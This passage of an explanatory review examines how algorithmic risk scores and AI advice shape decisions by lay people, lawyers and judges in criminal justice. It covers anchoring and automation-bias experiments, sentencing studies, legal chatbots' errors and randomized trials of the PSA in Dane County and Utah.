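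The researchers had expected people to anchor on the score if they saw it first. The table shows how far the average estimate was from the score.

| When people made the estimate | Average distance from the score |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the score | 18.8 points |
| After seeing it and revising | 13.3 points |
| With the score visible from the start | 16.1 points |

People who saw the score from the start made predictions further from it than people who answered first and then revised. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as an absence of anchoring. But the predictions of people who saw the score from the start were still closer to it than those of people who had not seen it, so the score did influence them. The experiment is evidence only against the idea that seeing a score first makes its influence stronger.

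The procedure may explain the result, because people who give an estimate and are then shown a score and allowed to revise may take this as a hint to change something. Laboratory studies that ask for a first estimate may therefore not understate a score's influence on someone who sees it first, like the Dane County commissioner. The order made no difference to how often yes-or-no answers matched the score, or to accuracy, which was about 57 percent in both groups.

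### Wrong advice about guilt

None of these experiments tests commission errors well, because a short profile rarely contains strong evidence that a score is wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) provided such evidence in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* by asking participants about guilt instead of future crime.

In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, toward guilt or toward innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

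One group saw the AI's rating first and could confirm or modify it, then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The other group did these steps in reverse order. The possible answers were high, medium and low. The table shows the results for the third case, where the AI was wrong.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment was correct | 49 of 74 (66%) | 28 of 76 (37%) |
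| With the AI's rating on screen: correct | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| With the AI's rating on screen: same as the AI | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |
| With the AI's rating on screen: "medium" | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating, which is how commission errors are usually counted, but the rating also seems to have affected people who didn't accept it. In the group that judged first, 49 people gave the correct answer before they saw the rating and only 32 did afterward. Many people in both groups chose "medium", apparently as a compromise between the witnesses and the AI, even though every witness pointed the same way. A judge who did this might put supervision conditions on someone who needed none.

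In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. The researchers removed the more ambiguous witness statements and had people give their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people put the probability of guilt at 18 on average if they had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating, and at 28 if they had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong rating moved judgments by about 10 points, even though the evidence was clear and the rating was no longer on the screen.

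Correct ratings made no significant difference in this experiment. Agudo and colleagues take this as a sign that good advice may help less than people expect, while bad advice does harm. But the cases were so easy that good advice could hardly help, so the experiment can't show how the benefits and harms would compare in difficult cases.

It also can't show how often people would accept a wrong prediction about a defendant's future. Seven witnesses who agree are much better evidence about a past crime than a criminal record is about whether the defendant will commit another. People might follow a wrong risk score more often because they have less reason to reject it.

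### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Answer people gave | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Percentage | 61% of the way toward the score |
| Vaccaro and Waldo, altered scores | Rating on the COMPAS scale | At least 35% of the way (57% by their calculation) |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Percentage | 37% of the way |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Yes or no | 10% of answers changed |
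| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Yes or no | 7.6% of answers changed |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the kind of answer participants gave. Percentages and ratings can record a small shift, but a yes-or-no answer changes only when the shift is large enough to reverse it. Pretrial release is closer to a yes-or-no question, so a score may change a judge's view of many defendants but the release decision for only a few.

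A score's influence also depends on how far it is from a person's own view. A score that confirms what someone already thinks can't move them far, however much they trust it. Vaccaro and Waldo made the influence easy to see by showing two groups very different scores for the same people. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants also gave the score more weight the further it was from the unaided estimate. This differs from the usual finding that people discount advice far from their own opinion, perhaps because these participants had not committed to an opinion before they saw the score.

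People's willingness to follow the tool may also depend on what they know about it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants before every revision that the program was right for 68 percent of defendants, and they suspect that this discouraged some people from following it. Agudo and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

Financial incentives probably explain less. In a further study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people followed the program more when paid to follow it, but not when paid for correct predictions. In their 2022 experiment, Fogliato and colleagues paid some participants twice as much for correctly predicting a new arrest as for correctly predicting none, and paid others the reverse. Before seeing the algorithm's advice, every group predicted an arrest in 57 to 59 percent of cases. But the larger reward was only 36 cents, so this is weak evidence of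 how fear of bad press affects a judge.

The evidence is mixed on whether feedback makes people rely less on the algorithm. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told some people the true outcome after each case and found no effect on reliance, but with only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed one. The 2022 experiment found that feedback reduced reliance. It used mostly hard practice cases, in which the algorithm was wrong about half the time, so feedback may reduce reliance mainly when it reveals many mistakes.

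### Newer evidence

Recent work mostly supports the finding that people rely on good advice too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets of decisions people made with AI advice, including predictions by 271 of the participants in the 2021 Pennsylvania experiment. The other data came from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time if it was wrong.

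These averages cover all ten datasets, so they may not hold for predictions of arrest. Still, they show how people can reject most bad advice and be less accurate than if they had always followed the AI. The AI was right in about 62 of every 100 disagreements. People accepted its answer in about 21 of those 62 and kept their own correct answer in about 30 of the other 38, so they were right about 51 times. Always following the AI would have made them right about 62 times, and always ignoring it about 38 times.

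Berger and colleagues attribute this loss to both kinds of error that Guo and colleagues distinguished: people follow advice too rarely, and they are not very good at telling when it is right. Encouraging people to rely on the AI more would address only the first kind of error.

Researchers have also started to test scores that come with explanations. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), participants rate a defendant's risk from 1 to 10 after seeing an AI's score and a short written reason for it, such as a pattern of earlier offenses. The older experiments used bare numbers or one-word predictions, so they didn't test whether a fluent explanation makes a wrong score more convincing.

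### From predictions to decisions

Participants in these studies work quickly and have little at stake. In the 2021 Pennsylvania experiment, the researchers excluded about 900 of the 1,438 participants for failing a check of whether they were reading the profiles. The rest spent a median of 10 seconds on each assessment. Even in a three-minute bail hearing, a judge has much more time, as well as two attorneys who can point out a mistake.

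Judges also have to consider more than risk. Among people sentenced for drug offenses in the Pennsylvania records, judges incarcerated 68 percent of those convicted of felonies and 21 percent of those convicted of misdemeanors, although the two groups had nearly the same rate of new arrests (47 and 45 percent). Judges evidently gave great weight to the seriousness of the charge. A score could therefore change a judge's estimate of risk as much as it changed these participants' estimates but affect the sentence much less.

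## Do legal professionals respond to scores differently from lay people?

Legal professionals seem to respond to scores as lay people do in most respects. Lawyers, police officers and paralegals give an algorithm's forecast a little more weight than the same forecast from a judge, as the public does, but they stick to their own first estimates somewhat more than lay people do. Experience appears to protect them from some biases but not others. It is harder to say how judges respond because the main comparison included very few of them. In one experiment, risk information made judges harsher toward a poor defendant and more lenient toward a better-off one, which neither automation bias nor anchoring explains well.

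### One forecast, three advisers

The main comparison comes from Kennedy and colleagues, who ran the judge-advisor forecasting task described earlier. In October and November 2022, they surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law enforcement or the law. About 42 percent were lawyers or law students, 31 percent had worked as paralegals, 29 percent had worked in law enforcement, and 22 percent had held other legal jobs. Some people belonged to more than one group. Only 2.8 percent, or about 29 people, had been judges.

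The researchers used profiles of eight real defendants from Broward County. They chose only people with COMPAS scores from 3 to 8, to avoid obvious cases. The profiles gave each defendant's age, sex, current charge, prior convictions and juvenile record.

After making a first forecast, participants saw a second estimate. They read that it came from a survey of 286 "people like yourself", a judge with more than 10 years' experience of criminal cases, or an algorithm that computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had built from thousands of past records. The number was the same whatever its supposed source.

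Participants mostly kept to their own views, with 79 percent giving the advice a weight below 0.5 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). They gave the judge's advice about 0.12 more weight than the crowd's, and the algorithm's about 0.06 more than the judge's. Kennedy had published a similar experiment on a national sample with Waggoner and Ward in 2022, which allows a rough comparison with the public.

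| | Professionals | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the advice less than half the weight | 79% | 72% |
| Extra weight on the judge, compared with the crowd | 12 points | 7 points |
| Extra weight on the algorithm, compared with the judge | 6 points | 6 points |
| Extra weight on the algorithm, compared with the crowd (sum of the two rows above) | 18 points | 13 points |

Legal professionals and lay people ranked the three advisers in the same order and preferred the algorithm to the judge by the same margin. If a legal career made people suspicious of algorithms or especially respectful of judges, the professionals' margin should have been smaller.

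The professionals discounted the crowd more heavily, but its label, "people like yourself", may have meant different things to the two groups. A lawyer could reasonably take it to mean other lawyers. Kennedy and colleagues describe this source sometimes as the public and sometimes as the participants' peers. The result could therefore show that lawyers think little of the public's forecasts or of other lawyers' forecasts.

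The 18-point preference for the algorithm over the crowd is slightly larger than the 12- to 16-point gaps that Logg and colleagues found among the public. It looks different from their result for national security professionals, who relied little on advice from either source. But only 70 professionals took part, so that study could easily have missed a modest preference.

### How much difference would the lead make?

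Kennedy and colleagues also measured how far each final forecast was from the advice, and on this measure the algorithm's lead over the judge nearly disappears. Forecasts were about one point closer to the advice when it came from the algorithm than when it came from the judge, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were about six points further from the advice when it came from the crowd than when it came from the judge. In the national sample, the corresponding differences were 2 points for the algorithm and 3.5 points for the crowd, and both were significant.

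The two measures conflict less than they seem. Suppose a lawyer first puts the chance of a new felony at 40 percent and then sees an estimate of 60 percent. An extra 0.06 of weight moves the lawyer another 1.2 percentage points (0.06 × 20). The final distance also depends on where each person started, and that variation makes such a small difference hard to detect. The preference for the algorithm over the judge is probably real, since it appeared in both samples, but a shift of one percentage point would rarely change what happened to a defendant.

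The preference may also be sensible. The algorithm's label mentioned thousands of past records, while the judge's mentioned one person's career. The meta-analysis described earlier found that people give more weight to advice that seems high-quality, and lawyers may think that an algorithm drawing on thousands of cases is likely to be more accurate.

Kennedy and colleagues measured movement toward the advice, but not whether it improved forecasts. They also didn't give any participants advice with a detectable error. Their experiment is good evidence that legal professionals share the public's algorithm appreciation, but it can't show that they over-rely on algorithms.

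The study is also much better evidence about lawyers than about judges. The researchers found no significant differences between professions, although they had thought that police officers and paralegals might resent an algorithm that replaced their own advice. They left the 29 judges out of this comparison because there were too few to analyze separately. Many of the other participants may never have worked on a bail hearing, since the sample was not limited to people in criminal justice.

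### Warrants and sentences

The same 1,019 people took part in two more experiments. In one, they imagined that they were a judge and that investigators had asked them for a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. A source had identified the suspect with 75 percent confidence. Depending on the participant, the source was an anonymous informant who had seen surveillance footage on television, an eyewitness who had looked through mugshots, or a facial recognition program that had analyzed the footage.

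On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the warrant was about 5 points higher when the source was the eyewitness or the program than when it was the informant. Support was almost identical whether the 75 percent figure came from the eyewitness or the program. The paper's introduction reports that participants relied on facial recognition more than on eyewitnesses, but the results show no such difference.

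In the other experiment, participants sentenced a defendant with no criminal history who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The state's guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years in prison. Someone who had evaluated the case called the defendant low-risk and recommended two years. Participants then chose a sentence from 1 to 20 years.

They stayed closest to the recommendation when it came from a probation officer or the prosecutors. Their sentences were further from it, by similar amounts, when it came from an experienced judge or an algorithm.

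| Decision | Most influential source | Position of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new felony | Algorithm | Slightly ahead of a judge, well ahead of a crowd |
| Search warrant | Eyewitness and facial recognition | Level with an eyewitness, ahead of an informant |
| Prison sentence | Probation officer and prosecutors | Level with a judge, behind both of the others |

Kennedy and colleagues offer several explanations for the sentencing result. People may trust an algorithm to forecast what someone will do, but not to decide what punishment that person deserves. Participants may also have been wary because American courts don't yet use algorithms to recommend sentence lengths. Or a plea for leniency may carry more weight when it comes from someone who would normally favor severity, such as a prosecutor.

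A recommendation above the guidelines would test this last explanation. If prosecutors are persuasive because leniency is out of character for them, their advantage over the other sources should shrink or vanish when they ask for 20 years. The experiment used only the two-year recommendation, so it can't distinguish between the explanations. It also lacked a control group that received no advice, so it doesn't show how far any of the four sources moved sentences below the guidelines.

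The result still matters for courts because it fits the earlier suggestion that judges might follow an experienced officer more readily than a risk score. When the human adviser was an officer with a recognized role in the case, the officer's advice had more influence than the algorithm's.

### Stated and behavioral trust

After the forecasting task, Kennedy and colleagues asked participants why they had or had not trusted the algorithm's advice. One participant wrote that algorithms were not very reliable for human behavior, but had fully adopted the algorithm's forecasts. Another wrote that algorithms were good, but had given the forecasts no weight. The researchers conclude that stated trust is a poor guide to behavioral trust, meaning how much people use the advice.

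These examples don't show how common the mismatch is. In a sample of more than a thousand people, a few would contradict themselves even if stated and behavioral trust usually matched. Kennedy and colleagues cite earlier research that found surprisingly little correlation between how much people say they trust a computer system and how much they use it, but they report only examples, not a correlation, for their own participants.

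Some of the apparent conflict also comes from comparing answers to different questions. Comments about the algorithm's forecasts were slightly more positive, on average, than comments about the judge's or the crowd's. But when the researchers asked everyone at the end of the survey about the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing, negative comments outnumbered positive ones. A lawyer could believe, without contradiction, that an algorithm forecasts crime better than a judge does and that courts shouldn't use it, for example because it might be biased or because defendants can't question it.

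Participants were often as critical of human advisers as of algorithms. One lawyer with almost 40 years in practice explained that a local judge had been in diapers when the lawyer passed the bar exam. Such participants may say they distrust algorithms because they distrust everyone's judgment except their own. This fits the finding that most participants gave every source less than half the weight.

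Legal professionals' stated attitudes toward algorithms may also not reflect how they treat the tools they use. In interviews before the survey, most did not realize that tools they often used were algorithms. A lawyer could therefore say that she would never trust an algorithm in court and still consult presentence reports that include COMPAS scores.

Judges' stated views are moderately favorable. *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments* (Jonnson and Viljoen, 2020) surveyed 170 judges, nearly all American. Eighty-one percent approved of using risk assessment tools at sentencing, and 72 percent approved for pretrial detention. But only 8 percent thought a tool's results should count for more than clinical opinion, while 51 percent thought they should count for less. Most of the judges who added comments raised concerns, especially about accuracy and bias.

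These answers may not show how much judges rely on scores, because judges' accounts of their own decisions have not matched their behavior well in earlier studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research from 1975 in which judges claimed to consider many factors in setting bail, including criminal history, employment and ties to the area, but appeared to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a simple rule using only two factors best predicted the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants. Dhami later found a similar pattern in records from two British courts. If judges overestimate how many factors they weigh, they could also be wrong about whether a score influences them.

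### A poor defendant and a better-off one

Experiments can show a score's effect on judges without asking them to describe it. For *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) recruited 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a case about a man convicted of a drug offense, then chose probation, jail or prison.

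The man was a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school in two versions, and a computer technician with a degree in the other two. One version of each story also included risk assessment information, and everything else stayed the same. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary that quotes the article at length, gives the chance that a judge chose jail or prison.

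| | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Better-off defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

Judges were more lenient toward the poorer man without risk information and toward the better-off man with it. The two changes almost cancel out, so the average incarceration rate across both defendants is about 53 percent in either condition. Looking only at that average would suggest that the information had no effect.

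Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by two purposes that judges often try to balance at sentencing: punishing a past crime in proportion to the offender's blame, and preventing future crimes. Poverty can make an offender seem less to blame but more likely to commit another crime. On this account, the risk information drew judges' attention to prevention, so they treated the same facts about schooling and work as signs of risk instead of reasons to assign less blame.

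Neither anchoring nor automation bias easily explains this result. Both men had the same assessment, so if judges had anchored on it or followed it uncritically, it should have moved sentences for both men in the same direction. Instead, the assessment seems to have changed how judges interpreted the rest of the file. Green and Chen found a similar shift in priorities in the laboratory work mentioned earlier.

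Judges who reasoned this way in a real case might also count schooling and work twice, since some tools, including COMPAS, already use them to calculate the score.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Assuming four equal groups of 85 judges, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 30.5-point difference between the two changes runs from about 10 to 51 points. The researchers also warn that their experiment may overstate the effect in real cases. They deliberately chose a borderline case that could have led to either probation or incarceration, and a drug offense, which people may associate with poverty. In court, a judge would also have a thicker file and hear from the defendant and both attorneys. The result held after the researchers adjusted for the judge's sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

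The experiment shows that sentencing experience doesn't prevent this kind of distortion. It had no lay participants, so it can't show whether the public would have reacted the same way.

### When the file already tells the story

Jonnson and Viljoen found a weaker effect in an experiment that accompanied their survey. In it, 139 of the judges read about a teenager named Steve who had pleaded guilty to a minor theft. Some read a file describing violence, truancy, drug use and a suspected gang connection, and others read one describing a steady job, commitment to school and remorse. Half of the versions added that someone using an empirically supported risk assessment tool had rated Steve as high or low risk, matching the description.

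| Judges' recommendation | No tool mentioned | With the tool's rating |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk Steve: group home or custody | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| High-risk Steve: intensive program | 78.6% | 96.0% |
| Low-risk Steve: group home or custody | 2.9% | 0% |
| Low-risk Steve: intensive program | 16.1% | 12.1% |

The rating had no significant effect on where judges wanted to send Steve. It also didn't make them more pessimistic about him, although the researchers had expected a "high risk" label to do so. Judges who read the description of a troubled Steve were much more inclined to think he would be a lifelong criminal, with or without a rating.

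A careful reader should respond this way, because the rating added little to what the file had already made plain. Skeem and colleagues had chosen a defendant whose proper sentence was unclear, which leaves more room for a risk assessment to affect the outcome.

But the experiment was too small to show that ratings don't affect placements. Only 28 judges saw the high-risk file with a rating, and 45 saw it without one, so an effect of 15 points could easily have gone undetected. Only about 9 percent of invited judges responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in risk assessment.

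Jonnson and Viljoen concluded that the rating led judges to recommend more intensive programs for the high-risk teenager. The evidence is suggestive, since the test of whether the rating's effect depended on the teenager's risk fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). They have firmer evidence that judges agreed more about his program when they saw the rating (p = 0.009). More agreement is good if it means similar teenagers get similar treatment. However, a wrong rating could also bring judges into agreement, and fewer of them would then reach a different answer by examining the case themselves.

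A category such as "high risk" can also mean different things to different professionals. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, asked 309 people who worked in juvenile justice about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. About 79 percent were probation officers and 15 percent were judges or magistrates. They read that a tool had rated the boy's risk as low, moderate, high or very high, then estimated the chance he would reoffend within a year and how likely they were to order or recommend placing him away from home.

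Participants estimated a higher chance of another offense when the risk category was higher, and those with higher estimates were more likely to favor placement. But the category had no simple, significant relationship with the placement decision. McPhee and colleagues conclude that participants relied on their own interpretations of the categories. If one officer reads "high risk" as a 40 percent chance of another offense and another reads it as 80 percent, only the second might want to remove the boy from his home. The researchers also varied the boy's race, which did not significantly change this pattern.

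Of the 533 people who answered an attention check about the boy's risk level, 123 got it wrong, and errors were especially common when the level was very high. The researchers excluded everyone who failed any attention check, so the results describe people who had noticed the rating and may overstate its effect on busy professionals who skim the file.

### Does expertise protect people from bias?

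Research on other biases offers some support for the idea that legal experience protects people from bias. *Biases in legal decision-making* (Teichman, Zamir and Ritov, 2023) compared prosecutors and defense attorneys with law students and lay people. An irrelevant anchor affected the decisions of the students and lay people, but not those of the legal professionals.

Two other biases influenced all the groups, including the professionals, to a similar degree. One was outcome bias, which leads people to judge a decision by how it turned out. For example, they might consider a driver more careless because a pedestrian happened to be in the road. The other was anti-inference bias, a reluctance to hold someone liable based on evidence that requires an inference, even when it is as strong as direct evidence.

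The anchoring result conflicts with the dice study, which found that expertise and experience did not reduce the effect of irrelevant numbers. It also conflicts with *Anchoring Legal Standards*, by Feldman, Schurr and Teichman, which found that anchors changed how both experienced lawyers and students interpreted vague legal standards. Teichman worked on both papers in this second conflict, so it can't simply reflect rival researchers with different methods and expectations.

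The type of question may explain part of the difference. Lawyers may rely more on a number when applying a vague standard than when making a familiar decision, where they already have a sense of the usual answer. But in an earlier German experiment, experienced trial judges moved toward a sentence proposed by a computer science student, even though sentencing was familiar to them. A nonsignificant effect among professionals also doesn't prove that they are immune, especially if the effect among lay people was modest.

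Experience seems to help most where legal training teaches people what to ignore. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (2020) compared 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal attorneys with 64 other people. Gruesome language and the participants' own physical arousal influenced the judges and attorneys less. They were also less biased in how they rated and punished accidental harm. Like the other participants, they still thought harm was worse when someone caused it on purpose.

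Law school and legal practice teach people to set aside gruesome details and to separate accidents from crimes, but give them much less practice in turning a criminal record into a percentage chance of rearrest. Forecasters need to learn how their predictions turned out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suspect that immediate feedback explains why lay people did relatively well in an experiment by Dressel and Farid, which told participants right after each prediction whether it was correct. Lay people were considerably less accurate in studies without such feedback. A judge may have seen thousands of defendants over 20 years and still have had less useful feedback than those participants.

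Under the formula for the best weight on advice, an expert should rely on advice less than a lay person does only if the expert's estimates are more accurate or the expert's errors are more like the adviser's. In Kennedy and colleagues' experiment, slightly more professionals than members of the public gave the advice less than half the weight. If the professionals couldn't forecast better than the public, their confidence in their own forecasts would have made them less accurate, as it did for the national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested.

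An attorney's role may affect their baseline judgments more than their response to a number. Teichman and colleagues found that prosecutors were more inclined than others to call behavior negligent and to reach factual conclusions that supported a conviction. But the researchers found no support for their hypothesis that acting as a prosecutor or defense attorney changes how susceptible someone is to bias.

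Suppose a prosecutor thinks a defendant has a 60 percent chance of missing court, the public defender thinks 30 percent, and both see a score of 45 percent. If each gives the score a weight of 0.4, the prosecutor moves to 54 percent and the defender to 36. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, though both responded equally strongly. Both estimates are now more realistic if the score is accurate. But if it is wrong, for example because the database listed someone else's conviction, the commissioner hears two arguments that have moved toward the same error.

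### Advice from language models

Some advice in legal work now comes from language models, which can write a recommendation, explain it and cite sources. Bogert's experiments and the survey by Kennedy and colleagues both came before chatbots became popular.

*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that over-reliance on AI is particularly pronounced among judges and lawyers, who may see it as efficient, fast and impartial. It cites court filings in several countries that contained cases ChatGPT had invented. These filings show that some lawyers have submitted a model's output without checking it, but they can't show that lawyers do this more than other people. Invented citations in a court filing are unusually easy to expose, because opposing attorneys have good reason to look up the cases and a judge may publicize the failure. Mistakes from everyday uses of AI are less likely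 to be checked or publicized.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in decisions that people make with AI, including medical diagnoses, but reports that the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. If so, the same lawyer might copy a chatbot's research memo but challenge a risk score in open court.

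*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) studied legal AI models and their users in India. The models did well on established principles of contract law but made confident errors about newer changes to statutes at a rate of up to 31.7 percent. In a survey of 380 law students, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. Finding fabrications may have made them more careful, much as people turn away from algorithms after seeing them err, or careful students may find more fabrications because they check more. What students reported may also differ from what they do, and the paper leaves open whether professional experience reduces automation bias.

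Good design might help professionals benefit from a model without trusting it blindly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built with judges and courthouse attorneys for reviewing default judgments, which courts can enter when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The assistant checks case documents against a list of legal requirements and gives a recommendation on each, with citations for an expert to review. For requirements that involved searching many documents, it reduced users' errors by up to 62 percent and their time by up to 34 percent.

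That task suits legal expertise better than predicting rearrest does. If the assistant reports that a plaintiff has filed the required proof, an attorney can open the cited document and check. An attorney can check the PSA's inputs in a similar way, such as whether a missed court date really belongs to the defendant. But even after confirming all nine inputs, the attorney can't look up whether the defendant will come to court.

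## What happens to decisions when courts introduce risk scores?

When courts introduce risk scores, judges' decisions usually move a little toward the recommendations that accompany the scores. In two randomized trials, showing judges the PSA brought 5 or 6 more decisions in every 100 into line with its recommendation. Studies of Virginia and Kentucky found larger changes among defendants near a cutoff. Crime did not clearly fall in either trial or in Virginia, and judges kept rejecting many of the recommendations.

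### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, people in the courtroom received a printout of the defendant's PSA only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. County staff calculated scores for every defendant, so researchers can also check how often the commissioner's decisions matched recommendations he never saw.

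Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analyzed the first year of the trial, counting only each person's first arrest, which left 1,891 cases. The court ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the PSA printout and 948 with it. They concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on the decisions.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) divided the same cases by the PSA's recommendation. Their counts show that the printout did affect decisions, but in opposite directions for different defendants.

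| Recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

At these rates, the printout led to cash bail for about 28 people who would otherwise have received a signature bond and spared about 21 others from it, so the two changes nearly cancel out. By a simple test, the increase is statistically significant and the decrease falls just short (p = 0.08).

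The court's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without the printout and 75.5 percent with it, so the printout raised agreement by 5.6 points (standard error 2.0). In these data, 70 percent is the rate for recommendations judges had not seen, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report it as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had seen.

Without the printout, the court departed from the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases, so a change of 5.6 points means the printout eliminated about 19 percent of the disagreements (95 percent confidence interval, about 6 to 32 percent). In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, lay people working online gave in 23 percent of the time when a program contradicted them. A court official with two attorneys in the room apparently responded about as strongly as they did.

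Greiner and colleagues also found in the first year's data that the type and amount of bail varied much less from case to case when the printout was available. Anchoring on the grid's dollar amounts could explain this, but so could a deliberate decision by the commissioner to treat similar defendants alike.

The effect may have differed between women and men. Without the printout, 79 percent of women and 74 percent of men received a signature bond. With it, 84 percent of women and 72 percent of men did. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and the trial included only 400 women.

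### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the printout reduced mistakes and found no significant change. A false negative was a signature bond for someone who then missed court or was arrested, and a false positive was cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond.

Nobody can observe false positives directly, because the court never gave those people a signature bond. Random assignment gets around this problem. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would do well on a signature bond, so if the printout puts one more of them in every 100 cases on a signature bond, it must put one fewer on cash bail. This gives

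change in error rate = change in share given a signature bond who failed − change in share given a signature bond who did not fail

Researchers can observe both shares, which are percentages of all the cases in a group. The table gives the formula's results for the published counts.

| Outcome | Signature bond, failed | Signature bond, did not fail | Change in error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
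| Missed court date | 23.1% → 23.3% | 51.6% → 51.1% | +0.8 points (−7 to 8) |
| New arrest | 22.4% → 21.3% | 52.4% → 53.1% | −1.7 points (−9 to 6) |
| New violent arrest | 3.8% → 4.6% | 70.9% → 69.7% | +2.0 points (−3 to 7) |

These intervals are wide. To have the usual 80 percent chance of reaching significance, a change in the error rate would have to be about 10 percentage points for missed court dates or new arrests, and about 7 points for violent arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' records, which should make their estimates somewhat more precise.

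The trial had little chance of finding an improvement in accuracy. If the printout only moved decisions toward the recommendation, it changed about 5.6 percent of them. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by about 5.6 points, which is less than the trial could reliably detect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as reasonably powered and treat its null result as a sign that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. They are right that it isn't transformative, but the first year's data can't rule out that the printout made the court several points more or less accurate.

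The trial was better at measuring harshness. It could reliably detect a change of about 6 percentage points in the overall rate of cash bail, and the confidence interval for the change runs from about −4 to +4 points.

### The final results

The first year's data made up roughly a fifth of the trial's eventual total. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for all 30 months. The printout moved decisions toward the recommendations by a modest but statistically significant amount. People with high scores received cash bail more often, and people with low scores received it less often.

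Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, for example, 58 percent received a signature bond without the printout, compared with 45 percent with it. Nearly all of the difference went into cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19 to 30 percent. This may be one of the larger effects at any score, but it means that about 13 of every 100 people in this group had to find money for bail because of the printout.

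The printout had no detectable effect on the outcomes measured afterward. During the pretrial period, police arrested or cited 28 percent of defendants in the group with printouts and 27 percent in the other group. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not distinguish risk well in Dane County, where people with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail hardly affected behavior. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants.

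If the second explanation is right, the trial's outcomes are almost no evidence of how much the score influenced the court. If the printout changes one decision in 18, as in the first year's data, and one defendant in 20 responds to bail, the printout would change the outcome for about 3 defendants in every 1,000. A trial of this size could not detect so small an effect, whether the commissioner used the score well or badly.

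Because both attorneys also had the printout, the trial measured its combined effect on the judge and the attorneys. Some of the change could have come from a prosecutor who asked for cash bail after seeing a score of 5.

### Utah, where judges decided alone

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where a judge makes the first decision about release through an online system, without attorneys or a hearing. The judge reads the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and may search for the defendant's criminal history online before deciding. Defendants in a random group also had a PSA report in their file, and stayed in that group if police arrested them again.

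These conditions seem likely to produce automation bias. The judge has little information, and nobody is there to point out a mistake in the score or argue against the recommendation.

The paper uses the trial mainly to illustrate a new kind of score, which would estimate how much a decision changes a defendant's behavior instead of only how risky the defendant is. But its counts for 9,855 first arrests also show how the PSA affected decisions. Judges released 18.3 percent of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the PSA and 23.6 percent when they did. That is an increase of 5.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 3.7 to 6.9), or a relative increase of nearly 30 percent.

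Almost all of the increase was among defendants whom the PSA report recommended for release. Their rate rose from about 20 to 28 percent. For everyone else, the rate was about 15 percent without the PSA and 16 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

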